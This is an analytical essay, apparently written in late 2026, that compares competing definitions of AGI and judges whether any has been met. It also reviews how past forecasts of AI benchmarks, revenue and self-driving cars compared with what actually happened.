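No benchmark score can settle whether AGI exists, because a benchmark is only a proxy for general ability. Answering the question requires a definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many competing definitions in a table.

Five of the best-known definitions have little in common. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence in 2007. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by paid work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides the route to AGI into levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by a list of feats, which *How Far Are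 We From AGI* (2024) summarises.

| Definition | What it requires | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals across a very wide range of environments | Undecidable, because nobody can calculate the score and it has no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No |
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging AGI" | Matching an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes, since 2023 |
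| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Undecided, because there is no agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on tests of ten mental abilities | Not by GPT-5, which scored 57%; newer models apparently have no published score |
| Metaculus | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, assembling a model car, and high marks on hard cognitive tests | No, as far as is publicly known |

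GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test in typed text, which falls far short of the two-hour test Metaculus requires, with an interrogator who is trying to expose the machine. The model car task also requires a robot with good hands, so a system could excel at everything else and still fail.

### A score nobody can calculate

Legg and Hutter's definition applies to any agent, meaning anything that acts and can earn rewards. They measure its intelligence by how well it would do across every environment a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting most:

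Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over all environments. A game with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate any real system's exact score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as an increase in this score, but calls the score "hypothetical". Researchers can approximate it by testing an agent in a sample of environments. The AGI Society lists a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that uses computer-generated environments in much this way. Somebody would still have to decide how high a score counts as general,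 because the formula ranks agents but sets no threshold.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's definition is easier to apply. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), written the day after the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, concluded that the public evidence did not show that the model outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Astra's results are consistent with this conclusion. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

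The verdict is less secure if the charter covers only work done at a computer. Morris and colleagues note that "economically valuable work" seems to include physical jobs, but that OpenAI may not have meant them, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. On 19 November 2026, in *AI #195*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still treated it as uncertain whether machines capable of all remote work would arrive within a year. But the charter requires only "most" work, and a machine could outperform people at most remote work well before it could do all of it.

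OpenAI has also used other standards. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is precise, but it measures commercial success. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone can generate billions without being intelligent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less precise in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* He said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree about even the year it arrived.

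### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" means at least the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the remaining levels as the 99th percentile and better than everyone. Systems are compared only with people who have the skill, so a machine's English essays are compared with those of fluent, literate adults.

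Morris and colleagues rate ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as "Emerging AGI", so systems with an AGI label have existed for years. They place at the same level the claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough. They think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people have meant by AGI, and no public system had reached that level in 2023.

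The models of late 2026 would very probably pass on a list of tasks made up of essays, translation, programming, mathematics and exam questions. They would do worse on a list that gave a lot of weight to learning a job over several months. Morris and colleagues insist that the list include learning new skills, but they leave its contents to a future benchmark. Google DeepMind was still trying to fill this gap in 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

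Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, made one of the most careful attempts at a verdict in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition requires more skill than "Competent" but covers a narrower range of tasks, and he admitted that it leaves out most actual jobs.

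In November 2026 Mollick tried Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on several very different projects. Asked to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, it worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick judged it "almost" AGI, because in many tasks it was still much worse than people at some important part of the work. This is one person's impression, but he stated his definition first, and his answer disappointed both sides.

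### How to score 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of test results to find which human abilities are correlated. They chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
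|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into parts that carry their own points. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Long-term storage includes recalling an address from earlier in the day or summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared yesterday. There is no fixed set of questions for developers to train on. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and different graders may reach different totals.

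The total's biggest weakness is that strong abilities can make up for missing ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst part, but a sum doesn't reflect that limit. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 0% instead of 57%, because it scored zero for storing memories. The researchers admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that a system with 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

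The rules are also least clear for memory. Developers often work around a model's poor memory by giving it a very long record of the conversation or letting it search stored files, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of judging AGI claims, says the definition leaves open how to treat memory, as well as the weights and how to combine them. People also rely on notes, so a definition that bans them would need to explain why. But someone who had to look up everything that happened before today would struggle in most jobs, even with very good notes.

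Full marks are also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, and plenty of graduates would fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the tests, which include calculus and the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Nobody seems to have proved them wrong, but there don't seem to be any newer scores to check against. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on their original scores. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't show how close the best AI of late 2026 is to AGI.

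That autumn, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. Such a proof would hardly affect the total, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics and a model that proved the conjecture would gain nothing there. The definition's standard is an educated adult, so it doesn't require the ability to prove famous conjectures.

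### The argument in *Nature*

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that AGI was already here. They began with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that there is no "bright line" test, so people have to let evidence accumulate, as they do when they judge one another.

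Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence:

- Ordinary literacy and conversation, at the level of the Turing test.
- Expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and his co-authors held that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody requires a person to reach the third before calling them generally intelligent. They also answered many objections by comparing the models with individual people. To the objection that models make things up, they replied that people have false memories. To the objection that models lack bodies, they cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.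 Models also need far more examples than children do, but they argued that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength is as good as one who took a single year.

This comparison is a useful reply to anyone who expects AGI to be perfect, but the tiers don't measure what the definition requires. Success at an olympiad, like success at chess, is good evidence of wide ability in a person but much weaker evidence of it in a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point in the comments on Daily Nous, where he says that knowing a human produced an answer is relevant because we then know something about how it was produced.

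Maudlin goes further, arguing that good answers alone can never prove intelligence, because a gigantic table with a stored reply to every possible message could hold a perfect conversation and nobody would call it intelligent. He may be right about intelligence, but most forecasts in this field concern what machines will be able to do. Simon's prediction that machines would do any work a man can do would come true even if they did it with a table. Morris and colleagues exclude questions about inner workings from their definition for much the same reason.

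Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and his co-authors define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it biased towards humans to require tasks that involve moving a body. They can leave those tasks out, as several other definitions do, but then their definition should say so. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

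The best-known reply also appeared in *Nature*. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that AGI used to mean flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his co-authors could declare success only by redefining it as good performance on tests. It cites an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back and the models tended to answer confidently.

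That is a weakness, since a skilled adult is supposed to know when to hold back. Their economic evidence is weaker. It includes an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast, and a machine may be able to do work that no employer has yet given it.

The practical, economic reading of artificial general intelligence was there from the beginning, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues are only half right about the history when they treat it as a recent dilution. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which Morris and colleagues reproduce, requires general knowledge and reasoning, but also systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg and Ben Goertzel, who made the term popular, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Chen and his co-authors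 started from a very similar definition rather than inventing an easier one, but they accepted rather undemanding evidence that it had been met.

Gary Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with many others. He, Quattrociocchi and Capraro praise it for requiring reliability beyond curated tests, although it too defines AGI by a collection of tests.

By the end of November, Chen and his co-authors could also cite the Riemann proof as evidence for the third tier. Few people make breakthroughs of that sort, though VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The proof strengthens the case that machines can reach extraordinary depth, but it does not address the objection about breadth.

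### "I do think we're there"

After GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and, speaking for himself, said, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Bauschard points out that OpenAI did not officially declare AGI.

The AGI Society, which publishes a research journal on the subject, responded on 10 September. It found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It then assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, which included conversational tests, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and holding down a job. The society concluded that no generally accepted test exists and that nobody had evaluated Astra on several of the proposed abilities. For the Turing test, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

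The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. If one program proves theorems, another drives cars and a third folds laundry, that does not make any of them general. Days after the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

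Brockman and Huang had both been more specific earlier in 2026. R&D World reports that Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He defined AGI as an AI that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He may reasonably have changed his mind by September because Astra was so much better, but he gave no figures showing that it met his description. Huang had already announced that AGI existed, and his standard then was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

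Goertzel tried Astra and was less impressed. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas still held that AGI had arrived with the first large language models. He argued that a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, and he treated how well it does them as a separate matter.

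### Which way has the bar moved?

Musser describes a reversal of the AI effect, in which the leading AI companies try to erase the boundary between machines and people that the field used to keep redrawing. On this account, companies selling AI lower the standard for machine intelligence that sceptics raise.

There is decent evidence that the standard for artificial general intelligence has been lowered. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while the company's president later spoke of tasks on a computer. The change is smaller if the charter never included physical work, but the requirement has still gone from "outperform" to "be able to do". Huang's standard of a billion-dollar app is lower than any of the five definitions in the table, since one lucky product could meet it.

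Companies that sell AI can also raise the standard for AGI. Chen and his co-authors blame some of the excessive demands, such as perfect reliability and revolutionary discoveries, on industry leaders, who would profit from systems that met them. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything.

According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, Musk declared on 22 November 2026, after the Riemann proof, that superintelligence was here, but he didn't name a model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. LeCun's physical examples count against Musk's claim, because superintelligence is supposed to be better than a teenager at more or less everything, but they don't count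 against definitions of artificial general intelligence that leave out physical skills.

It is harder to show that a particular sceptic has raised the bar. In 2022 Marcus, the obvious candidate, defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with human-like resourcefulness and reliability, which is roughly what he asked for in 2026. He also named five tasks that year: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into formal ones. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is still a problem for AI, but the proof task now looks very nearly done. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

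### Close to a vague destination

People can also start disagreeing about AGI without anyone changing a definition. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that disagreement over a vague destination grows as people get nearer to it. For example, two people driving from Edinburgh to London, about 400 miles, may differ on whether they will have arrived at the ring road or at Trafalgar Square, some 20 miles further on. The difference hardly matters when they set out, but at the ring road one will say they have arrived and the other will say they have an hour to go.

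Similarly, in 1997 it mattered little whether AGI meant matching the median adult at desk work or outperforming people at most paid work, because no machine was close to either. By late 2026, a model could plausibly have met one definition and not the other. Irving's argument explains why the dispute over definitions grew as the machines improved, even if everyone involved was honest.

Loud disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is only weak evidence that it is close, because commercial incentives could produce such disagreement at any distance. The definitions of AGI may also be far apart. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at their fourth level, two above "Competent". The most demanding is what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That is close to high-level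 machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected on average in 2042.

Others deny that AGI is a definite goal that could be reached. Hanna and Bender argue that "AGI" has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology. In their view, people choose definitions that suit their financial interests or ideology, and use the term mainly to inspire awe, as they once used "AI". The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is itself meaningless, except as the statistical measure that psychologists derive from IQ tests. He compares that measure to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves.

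Hanna and Bender's criticism is right when the term "AGI" is used without a definition. Nobody can check Brockman's statement that "we're there", because he didn't define AGI. Their criticism is weaker against a definition with a published scoring method, whatever its makers' motives, because anyone who doubts that GPT-5 deserved 57% can repeat the tests. Pinker's objection doesn't rule out such a score either, since a total of ten abilities can be useful, as horsepower is, even if no single thing called general intelligence produces it.

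## Do AI milestones now come earlier or later than forecast?

Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as a machine reaching a certain exam score or folding laundry by a certain year, don't depend on how AGI is defined. Many such forecasts have reached their target dates since 2020. Comparing them with what happened can show whether forecasters tend to expect progress too soon or too late, though not when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s are of little use for this because so few had a clear criterion.

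### Exam scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on two new benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. MATH has problems from contests for top US high-school mathematicians, and the computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. The best model scored about 7% when MATH came out in January 2021. The benchmark's creators warned that larger models were improving only slowly and that substantial progress would require better algorithms.

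The superforecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, the superforecasters expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the actual score was 68%.

Steinhardt did much better a year later. In mid-2022 he predicted the scores for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback, since Steinhardt had found out within a year how wrong he had been.

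### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts in various fields, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Experts had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), while superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025, a result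 to which experts had assigned 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

An event given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, so one such result does not show that a forecast was bad. But all four errors are in the same direction. The results are far from independent, since one improvement in language models can raise every score at once, so it is safer to count them as one large miss than as four. If they were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about one in 500 based on the experts' forecasts and about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters'.

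The superforecasters' record on other subjects evidently didn't help much here. Over all 38 questions, they and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. (Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, so "nothing will happen" was usually a good answer.)

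The institute's later panel of experts made a similar mistake. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. However, a reader commented under the post that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A score of 14% would be about two problems, so the 2026 forecast was too low by about three.

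### Essays, laundry and Angry Birds

AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 specific tasks in both its 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared the researchers' median dates with what machines had done by 2023.

The 2016 forecasts look very good. By Alexander's count, machines did six tasks earlier than the median forecast date and were late with six, which is about what unbiased forecasts should produce. Respondents expected a machine to write a high-school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander says it happened. They were 90% sure of only one thing that then failed to happen, which was a machine beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

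Most of the tasks that came early involved language or programming, such as answering open-ended questions and writing simple Python code. The late ones included the video games Angry Birds and StarCraft, telephone banking, and folding laundry at the level of the best humans. Respondents had expected the laundry milestone in about mid-2021, but no machine had reached it when Alexander checked. The ability to assemble any Lego set was also still missing, but respondents had not expected it until 2026.

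The count of six early tasks is a little high. It includes transcribing speech in many accents and building a three-dimensional scene from a video. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey gives years in which machines learned to do these, but the table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet done. Without them, four tasks came early.

The 2022 survey did much worse: nine tasks came early and none came on time or late. Machines had already done three of the nine when researchers answered. For example, a program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the respondents expected a machine able to win that event in 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey ended, and Alexander's judges decided that it achieved another five tasks, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

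No task could have come late in this comparison, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023. But more tasks came early than the forecasts implied. If a group's probabilities are right, about a tenth of its tasks should arrive before the date to which it gave a 10% chance. Of the 29 tasks that machines had not already done, only about three should ever arrive that early. At least five did so within about a year.

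Researchers forecast AI milestones well in 2016 and badly in 2022, and Alexander suspects that they gave much the same answers both times. If they say "seven years" for every task that sounds moderately hard, and AI manages one of those tasks in 2023, the forecast is right when made in 2016 and six years too late when made in 2022. The dates partly support this, since the forecast for the median task moved three years later over the six years between surveys. It would have moved six years if researchers had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The joke that AI is always ten years away is therefore about half true of these forecasts, and so some of the accuracy in 2016 was probably luck.

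Forecasts for a few of the hardest tasks moved the other way. The median date for proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals went from 2066 in the 2016 forecast to 2037 in the 2022 one, and even 2037 now looks much too late. Zvi credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge together. If that proof counts, machines reached the milestone 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second. A strict judge could refuse to count it because a person was involved, but a machine would still have 11 years to prove a publishable theorem alone.

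### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had several years of surprises to learn from. That winter, 421 of them forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half of this unusual group expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2030.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that forecasters' median predictions for benchmark scores were mostly good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering and where 1 is the level of a human expert, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% predicted, 82% actual), and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% actual). They overestimated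 the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems (88% predicted, 80.9% actual).

The survey's forecasters were furthest off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a better one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. By contrast, they overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the actual share was about 0.6%.

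Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the contest, judged on Planned Obsolescence that she had also been much too pessimistic about revenue, but somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. She noted that this was the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 forecast AI milestones about as accurately overall as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores but differ by decades on when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about how closely those scores relate to replacing human workers.

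### How *AI 2027* is doing

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story about how AI might advance from 2025 until it far surpassed people in 2027. The project included many numbers so that it could check its forecasts later, and it has graded them twice.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of predicted change takes about eighteen months. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025 instead of in June, as the scenario had predicted. But OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

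The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. The authors averaged the results within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but the authors trust these figures less because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. One of their published curves, which forecast the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, also contained an error. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of the curve their model implied.

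In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as its working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the project had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which contained one of its worst misses. The scenario had also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. There was no sign that it had, and the project conceded this failure, which can't be expressed as a percentage.

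*AI 2027* is therefore running late, though less late than one might expect of such a dramatic story. Its timeline was not typical even of its writers' own forecasts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median of 2030 for AI that codes better than the best human programmers, which the scenario places in 2027. The grading also covers only the early part of the scenario, and the most important predictions are about 2027.

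### Self-driving cars

The best-known missed forecasts of recent years are car companies' promises of self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars, without steering wheels or pedals, in a commercial ride service by 2021. It had none in 2021, and the following year it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its driving system.

Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into taxis. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020 and started a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in the front passenger seat.

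Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By 2025 it was selling rides in several American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. A 2016 prediction that a member of the public could take a driverless taxi somewhere by 2021 would therefore have been right. But no car could drive itself in all conditions even in November 2026, as LeCun pointed out that month, so a prediction of cars that could drive themselves anywhere would still have been wrong.

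### The results together

In the table, "too slow" means that the forecaster expected slower progress than there was, and "too fast" means the opposite.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% on MATH by June 2022 | Superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | 50% | Too slow |
| 57% on MMLU by June 2022 | Superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | 68% | Too slow |
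| 8.6% chance of the Olympiad gold result | Experts in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold result | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| History essay in 2023 | AI researchers | 2016 | 2023 | None |
| History essay in 2025 | AI researchers | 2022 | 2023 | Too slow |
| Best humans beaten at Angry Birds in 2020 | AI researchers | 2016 | Not by 2023 | Too fast |
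| Laundry folded as well as the best humans in mid-2021 | AI researchers | 2016 | Not by 2023 | Too fast |
| 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 421 people who follow AI | Winter 2024–25 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | The same 421 people | Winter 2024–25 | 82% | Too slow |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | The same 421 people | Winter 2024–25 | 80.9% | Too fast |
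| $16 billion in revenue for three AI companies | The same 421 people | Winter 2024–25 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Late 2025 | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Driverless Ford cars in a ride service by 2021 | Ford | 2016 | None | Too fast |
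| More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Musk | 2019 | None | Too fast |

### Slow on tests, fast on the road?

People may underestimate how quickly AI will improve on tests and overestimate how quickly it will change the world outside them. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel making a similar point, that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones.

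AI milestones came earlier than the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 predicted. The forecasts for 2025 were more mixed: they were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. At least some forecasters seem to have learned from their earlier mistakes, but the experts who expected 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) apparently had not.

AI revenue was about twice what forecasters expected, and customers pay for AI because they use it, or at least hope to. Investment has also exceeded a forecast that many people thought was wild. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, put the likely total at $650–700 billion.

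Whether a product can reach people over the internet may better separate the milestones that come early from those that come late. A company can sell a new model to millions of customers within days of finishing it. To sell taxi rides, it needs vehicles, depots and permits, and has to satisfy itself that the cars are safe in each new city. The 2022 tournament offers some support from outside AI, since the same participants who underestimated language models overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

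But comparing car companies with forecasting tournaments doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of who made the forecast. Ford and Tesla had products to sell and investors to please, whereas the tournament rewarded people for accuracy. Car companies might also have been too optimistic about exam scores if they had forecast them.

The 2016 survey is a fairer comparison because the same researchers gave forecasts for every task. According to Planned Obsolescence, progress in language and programming was faster than forecast, while progress in robotics and games was slower. The difficulty of physical work could explain the delay with laundry, but not with Angry Birds and StarCraft, which are entirely software and which a program can play millions of times without damaging anything. Companies may have put their money and best researchers into language models after 2016 and lost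 interest in video games. If so, the forecasters misjudged what people would work on as much as how hard the tasks were.

### The choice of questions

A tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy in 2019 shows how much the mix of questions matters. Forecasters on Metaculus predicted 111 quantities related to AI, and by June 2023, 69 had clear outcomes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell within the range forecasters had thought possible. If forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the range, another tenth in the next, and so on.

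Taken together, the outcomes gave no evidence of bias in either direction, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could have been due to chance.

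Prieto doubts that all the questions were about AI progress. Some concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others concerned the number of new papers in a six-month period, which may depend on when conference deadlines fall. The forecasters also did only slightly better than chance, so there may not be much of a pattern.

Benchmarks are also an unusual subject for forecasts. Researchers usually build a new one because existing models do badly on it. A low starting score, such as 7% on MATH, leaves plenty of room for results to beat a forecast and almost none for them to fall short. When the best score is already 72%, as on SWE-bench Verified, a forecaster who expects the usual rapid rise can easily predict too high a score.

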